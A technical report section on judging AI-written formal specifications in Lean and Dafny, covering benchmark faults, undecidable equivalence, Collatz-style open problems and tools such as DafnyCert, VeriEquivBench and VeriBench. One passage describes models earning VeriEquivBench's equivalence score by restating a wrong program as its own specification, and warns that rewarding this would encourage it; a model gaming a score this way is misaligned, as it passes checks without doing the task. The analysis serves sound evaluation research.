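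Benchmarks in formal mathematics also contain errors. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers on 13 published versions of five collections of Lean theorems. One checker, for example, warns about a subtraction of natural numbers unless it can prove that the result isn't cut off at 0. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems. For 398 of these, there was either a machine-checkable proof that the statement was impossible to prove or vacuously true, or an axiom in the file that gave the answer away. Some errors are counted several times because the versions overlap, and a warning doesn't always indicate an error.

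Ammanamanchi and colleagues also measured how such errors affect scores. They corrected 20 theorems with proven faults, on which two AI provers had scored 0. One prover then solved 3 and the other 2. The faults had lowered the scores by adding impossible problems. In another collection, correcting theorems that were weaker than intended lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark can contain errors of both kinds, so a plausible overall score is weak evidence of the quality of its problems.

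Asking a model to find errors by reading is much less reliable than making it attempt a proof. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. In the CLEVER audit, agents had to argue why an equivalence proof was impossible, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding about a reference that remained after merging. The two tests differ in several ways, including the model and the types of error, but an agent that must defend its claim with a counterexample is less likely to raise false alarms.

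### Repairs and CLEVER's response

The audit describes each error, so it also serves as a list of repairs for CLEVER. Many of the repairs take a single line. Problem 72 needs one more clause, problem 45 needs a pair of parentheses, and problem 152 needs an arrow in place of an "and". Problem 72 was worded indirectly to hide the answer, and that wording also hid the missing clause from reviewers.

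For new benchmarks, Sosso and colleagues recommend running property-based tests and an AI reviewer on every reference before release. They argue that this combination is designed to catch the kinds of encoding error that affect 48 of CLEVER's references. Testing alone would not be enough, since the tests by Feng and colleagues flagged only 9 of those 48. The AI reviewer would have to catch most of the errors, or the tests would need to include invalid inputs.

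Neither specification is wrong in these mismatches, so the descriptions need to change. The audit recommends writing more precise descriptions, giving hints about the formal version, such as the types involved, and having a language model look for alternative readings until the description allows only one. For problem 30, a sentence on whether order matters would be enough. For problem 32, the description would have to state the tolerance. These changes make the test fairer, but they also change what it measures, since real users seldom write descriptions that allow only one reading.

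Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching off the Lean feature that silently declares undeclared symbols, since a mistyped name can otherwise change a statement's meaning without causing an error. They also recommend stating which versions of Lean and its library a benchmark requires.

By April 2026, VERINA's authors had addressed 15 of the 16 faults that Feng and colleagues reported and were reviewing the last one. CLEVER's authors had acknowledged all 18 faults reported in CLEVER but had not yet released corrections. After the larger audit, they accepted all its findings on CLEVER, and Sosso and colleagues report that the corrections are going into the next release.

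A corrected release will make older scores hard to compare with newer ones. At least five versions of miniF2F, the collection of competition problems, are in wide use, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that papers often don't specify which one they used. CLEVER's scores will need a version number too, because a model that matched 67 of the old references could do much better on the corrected ones without having improved.

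## When the equivalence is too hard to prove

Even with a correct reference and an unambiguous description, a comparison by proof can fail because nobody finds the proof. A search that ends without one has three possible explanations:

- The specifications differ, so the equivalence is false and no proof exists.
- The specifications are equivalent, and a better prover or a longer search would have shown it.
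- The answer depends on an unsolved problem, or on something that Lean's axioms do not settle, so no proof is within anyone's reach.

The failed search looks the same in all three cases. When Lean rejects a proof, it shows only that this proof is wrong, and even many rejections don't show that the theorem is false. The failed attempt at CLEVER's absolute value example needed only one more step, but two specifications that really differed could have produced the same error message.

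### Why no program can always decide

Scoring is hard because no program can correctly decide, for every pair of specifications, whether the two are equivalent. Such a program could also solve the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

To see the connection, take any program p that runs without input and consider two specifications for a function on the natural numbers.

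- Specification A requires the output 0 for every input n.
- Specification B requires the output 1 if p stops within n steps, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose specification A requires the output 0 for every input n, while specification B requires 1 if a program p stops within n steps and 0 otherwise. Both are easy to meet, and anyone can check an output by running p for up to n steps. If p never stops, B requires 0 for every input, so the two specifications are equivalent. If p stops after 500 steps, B requires 1 whenever n is at least 500, so they differ. A program that could decide equivalence for every such pair could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which is known to be impossible.

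The same pair shows that some true equivalences have no proof in Lean. Suppose two searches run side by side. One tries n = 0, 1, 2, ... until it finds an input on which A and B disagree. The other goes through all Lean proofs in order of length until it finds a proof that A and B are equivalent. If the specifications differ, the first search eventually finds the difference. If every true equivalence had a Lean proof, the second search would end whenever A and B are equivalent, and together the two searches would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for some programs p, A and B are equivalent but Lean has no proof of it, assuming that Lean proves only true statements.

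This result rules out a method that works for every pair of specifications, but it does not make any particular pair impossible to settle. Most programming exercises lead to comparisons that a competent person could settle, and when provers fail on those, it is usually for more ordinary reasons.

### A true claim that Dafny misses

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Dafny fails to prove something a person would consider obvious. The method `addPairwise` takes a non-empty list of integers and returns the sums of neighbouring elements (for example, [1, 2, 4] gives [3, 6]). Its postcondition fixes the length of the result and the value of every element, so each input has only one acceptable output.

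To have Dafny confirm this, Silva and colleagues compare the specification with itself. They call the method twice on the same input and ask for a proof that the results are equal. In simplified form, the check is:

```
method Check(n: seq<int>)
  returns (a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>)
  requires n != []
  ensures a == b
{
  a := addPairwise(n);
  b := addPairwise(n);
}
```

Dafny uses only a method's specification when it verifies a call, so the check passes only if the specification allows a single result. Here it fails. The specification implies that a and b have the same length and the same element in every position, but Dafny does not infer from this that the two lists are equal. The repair adds these lines after the two calls:

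```
  assert |a| == |b|;
  forall i | 0 <= i < |a|
    ensures a[i] == b[i]
  {
    assert a[i] == n[i] + n[i + 1];
    assert b[i] == n[i] + n[i + 1];
  }
```

The opening assertion states that the lengths are equal. The `forall` statement then proves that the two elements at each position i are equal, because both equal the same sum. With these lines, Dafny accepts the check.

The added lines all follow from the specification, so they contain no new information. They probably help because they mention `a[i]` and `b[i]`. An SMT solver applies a fact about every position only to particular positions, which it usually picks from the expressions already in the problem.

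A comparison with a reference can fail in the same way. Suppose the reference requires the result to equal a list that a helper function computes, and the generated specification describes the result element by element. The proof then also has to derive the equality of the lists from the equality of their elements.

Among the Dafny methods that Silva and colleagues examined, 587 have specifications that allow exactly one output for each input. Dafny proved this without help for 515 of them and failed on the other 72, so a script that treated every failed proof as evidence against the claim would have misjudged 12% of these methods. A longer time limit probably would not have helped, because the failed checks took a median of only 3.7 seconds. The eventual proofs of the 72 cases added a median of 32 lines. In 59 of them, the added lines included a lemma that calls itself, which is how Dafny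 expresses a proof by induction.

### Two open problems inside CLEVER

Two CLEVER problems depend on questions that mathematicians had not answered when Sosso and colleagues published their audit in 2026.

Problem 39 asks for the nth prime Fibonacci number, from a list that starts 2, 3, 5, 13, 89. A program that is correct for every n must always find another one, so proving it correct would also prove that there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers. Thakur and colleagues include a sample program that searches upwards through the Fibonacci numbers. Lean requires a proof that the search ends, and in its place they wrote `sorry` and a comment that termination is an open problem.

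The task in Problem 123 is to return, in ascending order, the odd numbers in the Collatz sequence that starts from a given number. Each step of the sequence halves the number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Starting from 5, the sequence is 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so the answer is 1 and 5. The *Collatz conjecture* is that the sequence reaches 1 from every positive integer. According to Sosso and colleagues, proving that a program meets the reference specification essentially requires proving the conjecture.

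A program could avoid an endless search by stopping after a fixed number of steps, sometimes called its *fuel*. Thakur and colleagues suggest fuel and approximate answers for such tasks. But a fixed limit can be too small for arbitrary inputs, and Sosso and colleagues give 1,000 Collatz steps as one example. Fuel helps only if the specification also allows the program to give up, which makes it a different task.

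In both problems, Sosso and colleagues say the obstacle is the correctness proof. The equivalence proof can still be easy. If a model defines the Collatz sequence in the same way as the reference, a prover only has to compare the definitions, whether or not the conjecture is true.

An equivalence can also be an open problem. As a constructed example, not from CLEVER, suppose the task is to return 1 if the Collatz sequence from n reaches 1, and 0 otherwise.

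```
def step (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

def reachesOne (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ k, step^[k] n = 1

def literalSpec (f : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  n > 0 → (reachesOne n → f n = 1) ∧
          (¬ reachesOne n → f n = 0)

def shortSpec (f : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  n > 0 → f n = 1
```

`step^[k] n` means `step` applied k times to n. `literalSpec` restates the task. A model might write `shortSpec` instead if it treated the conjecture as true.

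If the conjecture is true, every positive n reaches 1, so both specifications require the output 1 and are equivalent. If it is false, some positive n never reaches 1. For that n, `literalSpec` requires 0 and `shortSpec` requires 1, so they differ. Proving or disproving the equivalence therefore means proving or disproving the conjecture. Proving that one specification implies the other is no easier, because each implication holds only if the conjecture is true. However, proving that a program that always returns 1 meets `shortSpec` takes only one line.

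An error in the reference for problem 39 creates a real case of this kind. The reference accepts a prime Fibonacci number r as the nth one if there is exactly one set of n − 1 smaller prime Fibonacci numbers. For n = 2, it accepts 3, because {2} is the only such set, and rejects 5, because {2} and {3} both qualify. For n = 1, the set must be empty, and there is exactly one empty set whatever r is, so the reference accepts any prime Fibonacci number, such as 13, as the first. Sosso and colleagues list this among the benchmark's errors.

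Now compare this reference with a correct specification, which requires 2 for n = 1.

- If there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers, a function that returns 13 for n = 1 and the right answer for every other n meets the reference but not the correct specification. CLEVER's equivalence theorem is false.
- If there are finitely many, no function meets either specification, because both require an answer for every n. CLEVER's theorem is then vacuously true.

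Proving or refuting this theorem requires determining whether there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers. Comparing the two specifications on each input separately avoids this difficulty, because they already disagree about the output 13 for n = 1.

### How the practical limit moved

In 2025, provers failed on problems that were far more ordinary. No approach in the original CLEVER evaluation proved more than three equivalences, and the equivalence proofs that the approaches did find were longer on average than the correctness proofs.

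By 2026, the best agents seldom failed to reach a conclusion. Sosso and colleagues counted how often each agent gave up or ran out of time in 805 attempts, five on each of the 161 problems. Two of the five were equivalence proofs. In the other three, the agent had to prove a program correct, once against the reference specification and twice against specifications it had written itself.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
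|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts, of 805 | 27 (3%) | 59 (7%) | 170 (21%) |
| Median time per attempt | 6.7 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Time limit | 1 hour | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Attempts that reached the limit | 2.8% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Median cost per attempt | $1.17 | not reported | not reported |

The published results also include the Claude agent's failures on equivalence alone. It failed on 4 of 161 problems with the simple prompt and on 2 with the guided prompt, or about 2% of its equivalence attempts, compared with about 4% of its correctness attempts. Across the two runs, it completed 115 equivalence proofs. Most of the remaining attempts ended with an argument that the specifications differ, which an agent can often make with a single counterexample.

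The median times for Claude and GPT-5.4 are shorter than the ten minutes the 2025 evaluation allowed, although that limit covered all the steps of a problem. So the longer limit can't fully explain the improvement. The models were newer, and the agents could search Lean's library and run Lean repeatedly on their drafts. Sosso and colleagues did not test these changes separately.

Kimi's median time is a weaker measure of its ability because the researchers ran it on their own cluster, where a typical turn took 27 seconds, compared with 12 for Claude and 7 for GPT-5.4. It also needed more turns. In the runs where Kimi used the most tokens, the extra tokens came from failed attempts, which used 17 to 20 million. Its successful attempts used 0.3 to 1.9 million, about as many as those of the other agents.

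Claude's costs show a similar pattern. The average proving attempt cost $2.26, almost twice the median, because a few attempts were very long. Those that ran for the full hour cost about $11 each. At the average price, attempting every equivalence in the benchmark once would cost about $360, which is affordable for an evaluation but not for a training run.

These results come from short, single-function puzzles. Sosso and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks move on to programs with several functions or whole repositories, where the comparisons may again be too hard.

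### What to do when no proof turns up

An evaluator that can't prove the equivalence can try to disprove it. For CLEVER's theorem, this means finding a function that meets one specification but not the other. For problem 72, the function that always returns false is enough. If Lean accepts the disproof, the specifications differ, but the disproof doesn't show which one is wrong. In earlier experiments by Sosso and colleagues, the AI prover Aristotle found errors in benchmarks by searching for proofs of the negated theorem. The search for a disproof can also fail, and for problem 39 it has to fail until someone settles the open question.

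Finding a counterexample is easier, because it takes only a single input-output pair that one specification accepts and the other rejects. But when specifications relate several outputs, as in CLEVER's absolute value example, a disagreement on one input does not prove that they differ. A search that finds no counterexample may also have missed one.

Silva and colleagues measured how often that happens. When Dafny could not prove that a specification allowed only one output per input, they searched for a second program that met the specification and an input on which the two programs gave different results. The search missed 268 (8%) of the 3,323 specifications that allowed several outputs.

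| Why the search missed a difference | Specifications |
|---|---|
| It could not generate any inputs or any alternative programs | 16 |
| It found no input that satisfied the precondition | 107 |
| It found fewer than 50 valid inputs, and none showed a difference | 49 |
| It found 50 or more valid inputs, and none showed a difference | 96 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on random testing, because the search had plenty of inputs. The alternative programs may have behaved exactly like the original, or the inputs may have missed the cases where they differed.

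A wrong specification can therefore pass its tests. In the constructed Collatz example, every starting number that anyone has tried reaches 1, so `shortSpec` would pass any practical test suite whether or not the conjecture is true.

Because VERINA can return "unknown" verdicts, Ye and colleagues report a range, which makes the undecided cases visible. The same calculation for CLEVER shows how much the provers have improved. In 2025, Claude 3.7 wrote 140 specifications that compiled and proved one of them equivalent, so the true number of matches was between 1 and 140. In the 2026 audit, the Claude agent with the simple prompt proved 59 equivalent and left 4 undecided, which gives a range of 59 to 63. The narrow range relies on the agent's arguments that the other 98 pairs differ, which Lean did not check.

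A range covers only the cases the evaluator knows to be undecided. If weak tests pass a wrong specification, both ends of the range are too high. For example, the whole range for Claude Opus 4.7 on VERINA's original tests is above its range on the larger VERINAPLUS suite, although the tasks are the same.

When nobody can complete the proof, Sosso and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge, whose verdicts are checked with property-based tests, and trying to verify a program against the generated specification. Their audit gives an idea of how reliable the judge would be. By the verdicts CLEVER's developers accepted, the GPT-5.4 agent identified 76 of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or helper, and the Kimi agent 62. The GPT-5.4 agent also blamed the reference in 8 of the 80 sound problems. Five of those were mismatches, but for the other three the Claude agent had proved a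 specification equivalent to the reference.

Tests are better at correcting a judge that wrongly labels two specifications different than one that wrongly labels them equivalent. A judge that labels them different can give an input and an output on which they disagree, and a program can often check that example. If the judge labels them equivalent, passing tests do not prove it right, so a wrong specification will be accepted when the judge and the tests miss the same unusual inputs.

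## Judging a specification without a reference

Comparing a specification with a reference requires a person to write the reference, which keeps benchmarks small. CLEVER and VERINA have fewer than 200 problems each. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) report in *VeriEquivBench* that two prominent collections of Dafny problems have only 215 simple examples between them. Sosso and colleagues also found errors in about half of CLEVER's references, so human-written references are not always reliable. Several groups have therefore tried judging a specification using the model's own program, tests or a language model's opinion.

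### Comparing the specification with the model's own code

VeriEquivBench contains 2,389 programming problems. Zeng and colleagues took 2,174 of them from LeetCode, a website for coding practice. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 invent the other 215 by combining topics such as graph theory and binary search. A model receives the plain-language description and writes a Dafny program together with its specification. To earn the *equivalence score*, the answer must pass two proofs:

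1. The program meets the specification.
2. The specification allows no output other than the program's.

Ordinary Dafny verification supplies the first proof. For the second, a script generates a small checking method. For the change method from the start of this report, it would look like this:

```
method CheckChange(paid: int, price: int)
  requires price <= paid
{
  var other: int := *;
  assume 0 <= other && price + other == paid;
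  var due := Change(paid, price);
  assert due == other;
}
```

The `*` stands for an arbitrary number, and the `assume` line restricts it to numbers that the postcondition allows. If Dafny proves the assertion, every allowed number equals the one the method returns. The proof succeeds here because both numbers must equal `paid - price`. If the postcondition required only that the change is not negative, `other` could be 1 while `due` was 2, and the proof would fail.

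Dafny ignores the method's body when it verifies a call, so the assertion compares two outputs that the specification allows. If both proofs pass, the program satisfies its own specification, and that specification allows only one output for each input.

A failed check is weaker evidence than a passed one. Zeng and colleagues ran the check on 50 expert-written examples from Dafny-Synthesis, a collection of simple tasks, and identified 14 as faulty. One is a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array. Its specification passed after they added a postcondition that the array's length stays the same. But a Dafny array can never change its length, so the new postcondition excludes no programs. The original specification was probably complete, and Dafny needed the addition only as a hint.

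### An exact description of the wrong program

A model can pass both proofs behind the equivalence score by restating its own code as the specification. For example, a change method with the body `due := 0` and the postcondition `ensures due == 0` passes, and so does any program with the precondition `requires false`.

Zeng and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which the task is to count the distinct ways of arranging n players in a knockout tournament. The model's program returned 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is the number of possible results of the n − 1 matches, and its postcondition required exactly that number. For three players this gives 4. The right answer is 3 if only the pairings matter, since any one of the three can sit out the first match, or 6 if the players' positions in the bracket matter too. The program still passes both proofs, and Zeng and colleagues report that it also passed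 85% of the unit tests a model had written for the task.

This weakness affected the benchmark's results. On the invented problems, with four attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest equivalence score, 2.65%. Many of its successes were simplified programs that did not meet the description's requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote well-formed Dafny for 73.79% of the problems but produced no complete solution, although it had solved 75.81% of an older, easier benchmark. These are 2025 models, so the low scores are weak evidence about current ones. The simplified programs matter more, because using the score as a training reward would encourage them.

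Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step for answers that earn the score. Grok 4, a model from xAI, turns the specification back into a plain-language problem, and Claude compares that problem with the original description. To make omissions easier to see, the researchers prompt Grok 4 to imagine the smallest program that meets the specification and describe what it does. For example, when a specification for checking a visitor's route through a museum required only that the answer be one of four status messages, Grok 4 described a function that approves every route.

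The published verdicts are a poor test of the judge, however. Claude scored the museum specification 0 out of 100, but its explanation compares the translation with a problem about mountain elevations. It scored the tournament specification 5, with an explanation about the revenues of a ski resort. Either the paper prints the wrong verdicts or the judge received the wrong descriptions. A third verdict does concern the right task. The researchers removed the requirement that consecutive rooms be connected from a museum specification, and Claude identified the omission and gave a score of 30.

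### Whether a specification allows only one output

Silva and colleagues judge the specification separately from the code. For an input x that satisfies the precondition, let A(x) be the set of outputs that the postcondition allows. Their tool, DafnyCert, sorts specifications by the size of A(x).

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong | A(x) has exactly one element for every valid input, and at least one input is valid |
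| Weak | A(x) has more than one element for some valid input |
| Infeasible | A(x) is empty for some valid input |
| Vacuous | No input is valid |

"Strong" here describes a single specification. It does not mean "at least as strong as the reference", because DafnyCert has no reference.

To prove that a specification is strong, DafnyCert uses the two-call check from the `addPairwise` example, which Silva and colleagues call a *harness*. Dafny has to prove

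P(x) ∧ Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

This shows that each valid input has at most one allowed output. Dafny also verifies the original program against the same specification, which shows that there is at least one. A precondition that no input satisfies would make the proof vacuous, so DafnyCert adds `assert false` to the end of the harness and rejects the certificate if Dafny can prove it. This test can miss a contradiction that Dafny fails to detect.

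The formula is the same one the equivalence score needs, but calling the method twice makes the proof easier because Dafny has facts about returned values that it lacks about arbitrary ones. For example, the single-call check by Zeng and colleagues fails on a method in the dataset that squares every element of an array, although the specification allows only one output. Dafny cannot determine whether the arbitrary array existed before the call, so it drops the check's assumptions about the array's contents. The single-call check proved 453 of the strong specifications in the study, and the two-call harness proved 515.

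### Proving that a specification is weak

When the harness fails, DafnyCert searches for a second program that meets the same specification and an input on which the two programs differ.

One method in VeriEquivBench takes the heights of a ladder's existing rungs, in ascending order, and the longest step the climber can take, and computes how many rungs to add. The method's only postcondition is that the result is not negative, but VeriEquivBench labelled the specification strong. DafnyCert replaced the method's body with `result := 0`, and Dafny verified the new program against the unchanged specification. DafnyCert then ran both programs on a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. The original returned 462, and the replacement returned 0.

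The certificate contains both programs and the input, so anyone can check it by running Dafny. A separate validator confirms that the original method and its specification are unchanged and that the certificate contains no unproved assumptions.

DafnyCert finds the second program by *mutation*. It makes many small changes to the original program, keeps the versions that still verify, and runs them on up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition. Random inputs rarely meet a strict precondition, such as that the rungs be in ascending order, so the tool reads common preconditions and builds suitable inputs directly. Without this step, it would have found no valid input for 346 methods.

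In a sample of 491 methods, at least one change to the method exposed a weak specification in 404 cases. The crudest change, replacing the whole body with default values such as 0, was enough in about 73% of those cases, so most of these weak specifications have the same defect as the four election theorems.

Larger verified systems have had similar gaps. Silva and colleagues cite a study of IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny, whose specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The study's researchers switched off the code that filters out repeated requests, and the system still passed verification.

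### How many labels the certificates overturned

Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 verified methods from VeriEquivBench and Dafny-Synthesis and found that about 85% of the specifications were weak. DafnyCert settled 3,570 automatically. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote certificates for 336 of the others, for about $90 in total, and the researchers completed the last four by hand. The labels do not depend on the agent's reliability, because every certificate had to pass the validator.

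The certificates contradict the benchmarks' own labels for 638 methods, or 16.3%.

| Methods | Number | Labelled strong, certified weak | Labelled weak, certified strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench, all | 3,692 | 315 | 303 |
| VeriEquivBench, files with one method | 1,534 | 252 | 88 |
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 19 | 1 |

VeriEquivBench gives each file a single label, which can be wrong for some of the file's methods, so the files with one method allow a fairer comparison. The benchmark labelled 359 specifications in these files strong, but 252 of them (70.2%) turned out to be weak. The human reviewers who labelled Dafny-Synthesis did better but also made mistakes. Of the 20 disagreements with their labels, 19 involved specifications that they had wrongly considered strong or whose tasks allow several answers.

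The VeriEquivBench labels are unreliable because they record how a specification was produced. Claude first translated each description into a specification that did not have to verify, which the benchmark labels strong. It then wrote a verified program with another specification, which the benchmark labels weak. Silva and colleagues inspected ten specifications labelled weak but certified strong, and all ten matched their descriptions. In five of these cases, the specification labelled strong for the same task had no postcondition, although Zeng and colleagues describe specifications with that label as omitting nothing from the description.

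The certificates only count the outputs a specification allows. A specification can allow only one output, and that output can be wrong, as in the tournament specification. The one Dafny-Synthesis specification that moved from weak to strong is a real example. It determines the output completely, but that output does not match the description, so the reviewers were right to mark it down.

Conversely, a correct specification can count as weak when a task has several right answers. If the task is to list the elements that two arrays share, [4, 5] and [5, 4] may both be correct, and a specification that allows both is weak by definition. Silva and colleagues therefore treat a weak certificate as proof of a wrong label only when the task has one intended result. Some of the 252 relabelled specifications may correctly describe tasks that have more than one. The method also excludes randomised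 programs, because it assumes that a program always returns the same output for the same input.

### Testing the specification on known outputs

Neither method uses independent information about what the task requires. Lahiri gets that information from tests. His measure, introduced earlier, checks that a postcondition accepts the correct output of each test and counts how many altered outputs it rejects. The postcondition may contain conditions on infinitely many values, which can't be checked by running them, so he has Dafny prove the result instead.

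For example, one test for the shared-elements task has the inputs [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] and the expected output [4, 5]. The script deletes the method's body, assumes that the inputs are these two arrays, and adds the line `result := [4, 5]`. If Dafny verifies the method, the specification accepts the correct output. The script then substitutes wrong outputs, each of which should make verification fail.

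GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that if an element is in the result, it is in both arrays, and that no element appears twice. The specification rejects [6], because 6 is not in the second array, but accepts [4] and [5], because it does not require the result to contain every shared element. It scored 0.6, although human reviewers had labelled it strong. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first requirement would repair it.

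Lahiri's measure has to treat a failed proof as a rejection. He defends this by pointing out that he tests altered outputs only after Dafny has verified the specification with every correct output. The two proofs differ in a single value, so if the specification also allowed the altered output, Dafny would probably prove that case too. This assumption is reasonable for small examples but not guaranteed to hold.

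The solver can also fail to confirm a correct output. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, it has to consider every smaller number as a possible divisor. Because of such failures and problems reading the Dafny files, Lahiri's tool could check only 64 of 153 specifications.

Tests also help settle what a description means. One task in the collection is to remove duplicates from a list. GPT-4 kept one copy of each repeated value, but the task was to remove every value that occurs more than once, and the tests exposed the difference. A test with three players would also expose the mistake in the tournament specification.

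The measure can find errors only on the inputs in the tests. Lahiri had three tests per problem and altered each output up to five times. The expected outputs can also be wrong. A correct specification for cubing a number failed because somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125.

Lahiri considered a stricter rule that would require the specification to allow only the expected output for each test input. He rejected it because it would give no credit to the incomplete GPT-4 specification and would penalise a correct one that allows both [4, 5] and [5, 4]. DafnyCert's definition of strength also penalises correct specifications that allow more than one output for the same input.

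### Asking a model whether the theorems match

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) has 884 tasks, each starting from a Python program. An agent has to translate the program into Lean, state theorems about it and prove them. Every task has a reference, a "gold" Lean file that human curators have reviewed, but a language model judges how well the specification matches, and no proof connects the agent's theorems to the gold file.

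Such a proof would be hard to set up. Each agent chooses its own data types, definitions and theorems, so its theorems are about a different Lean function from the gold theorems. As with translated theorems, plain logical implication would not help, because any two proved theorems imply each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore reads both sets of theorem statements and estimates how well they match.

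In one task on Stanford's *VeriBench* launch page, a function copies data into a buffer and must refuse if the data does not fit. The gold theorem states that if the copy succeeds, the source is at most as long as the destination. An agent that only restates what the function returns would miss this safety condition. The gold theorem is weak on its own, because a function that always refuses to copy also satisfies it. A complete specification would also need a theorem requiring the copy to succeed whenever the data fits.

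The score for an agent multiplies three numbers and takes the cube root, so a low value for any one of them pulls the result down. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4, the result was

(1.000 × 0.237 × 0.102)^(1/3) ≈ 0.289

One system's files all compiled, and its rate of theorems proved without a placeholder was 0.237. The judge scored its match with the gold theorems at 0.102, and no system scored above 0.156 on this match. Miranda and colleagues conclude that stating the right theorems is at least as much of a bottleneck as proving them.

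That conclusion depends on the judge, and the evidence that the judge is reliable is modest. The abstract that Miranda and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML reports a correlation of 0.70 between the judge's scores and those of five human raters. An earlier preprint of *VeriBench* gives 0.70 as the correlation after the judge's scores were adjusted to fit human ratings, and 0.52 as the correlation before adjustment. The later preprint reports 0.61 for a separate judge built on Codex, and warns that this figure does not calibrate the Claude judge that produced the benchmark's scores.

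The rank correlations are lower, at about 0.32 and 0.38, which means that the judge often orders the files differently from the human raters. The judge may still be good enough to show that the average match is poor, but its verdict on a single specification would be unreliable. The gold files are also unfinished. The launch page gives a rate of about 0.57 for gold proofs that still contain Lean's placeholder, so some of the theorems the judge uses as a standard may be false.

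### What each method trusts

Every method relies on something that it does not check, and its errors follow from that.

| Method | What it trusts | Wrong specification it can accept | Correct specification it can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of equivalence to a reference | The reference | One with the same mistake as the reference | A different defensible reading of the task |
| Equivalence score (Zeng and colleagues) | The model's own program | An exact description of a wrong program | One that allows several right outputs |
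| Strength certificate (Silva and colleagues) | The assumption that each input has one right output | One that fixes the wrong output | One that allows several right outputs |
| Tests with altered outputs (Lahiri) | The expected outputs | One that is wrong only on other inputs | One that conflicts with a faulty test, or that the solver cannot check |
| Model judge (Miranda and colleagues) | The judge and the gold theorems | One that the judge mistakes for a match | One that the judge fails to recognise as a match |

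Strength certificates and tests work well together. If a specification allows exactly one output for each input and accepts a test's expected output, it must reject every other output for that input, so nobody has to invent wrong answers for the test. One test with three players would be enough to reject the tournament specification. A strong specification that passes all its tests can still be wrong on inputs the tests leave out. If a task has several correct outputs, the tests also need wrong outputs that somebody has checked are wrong.
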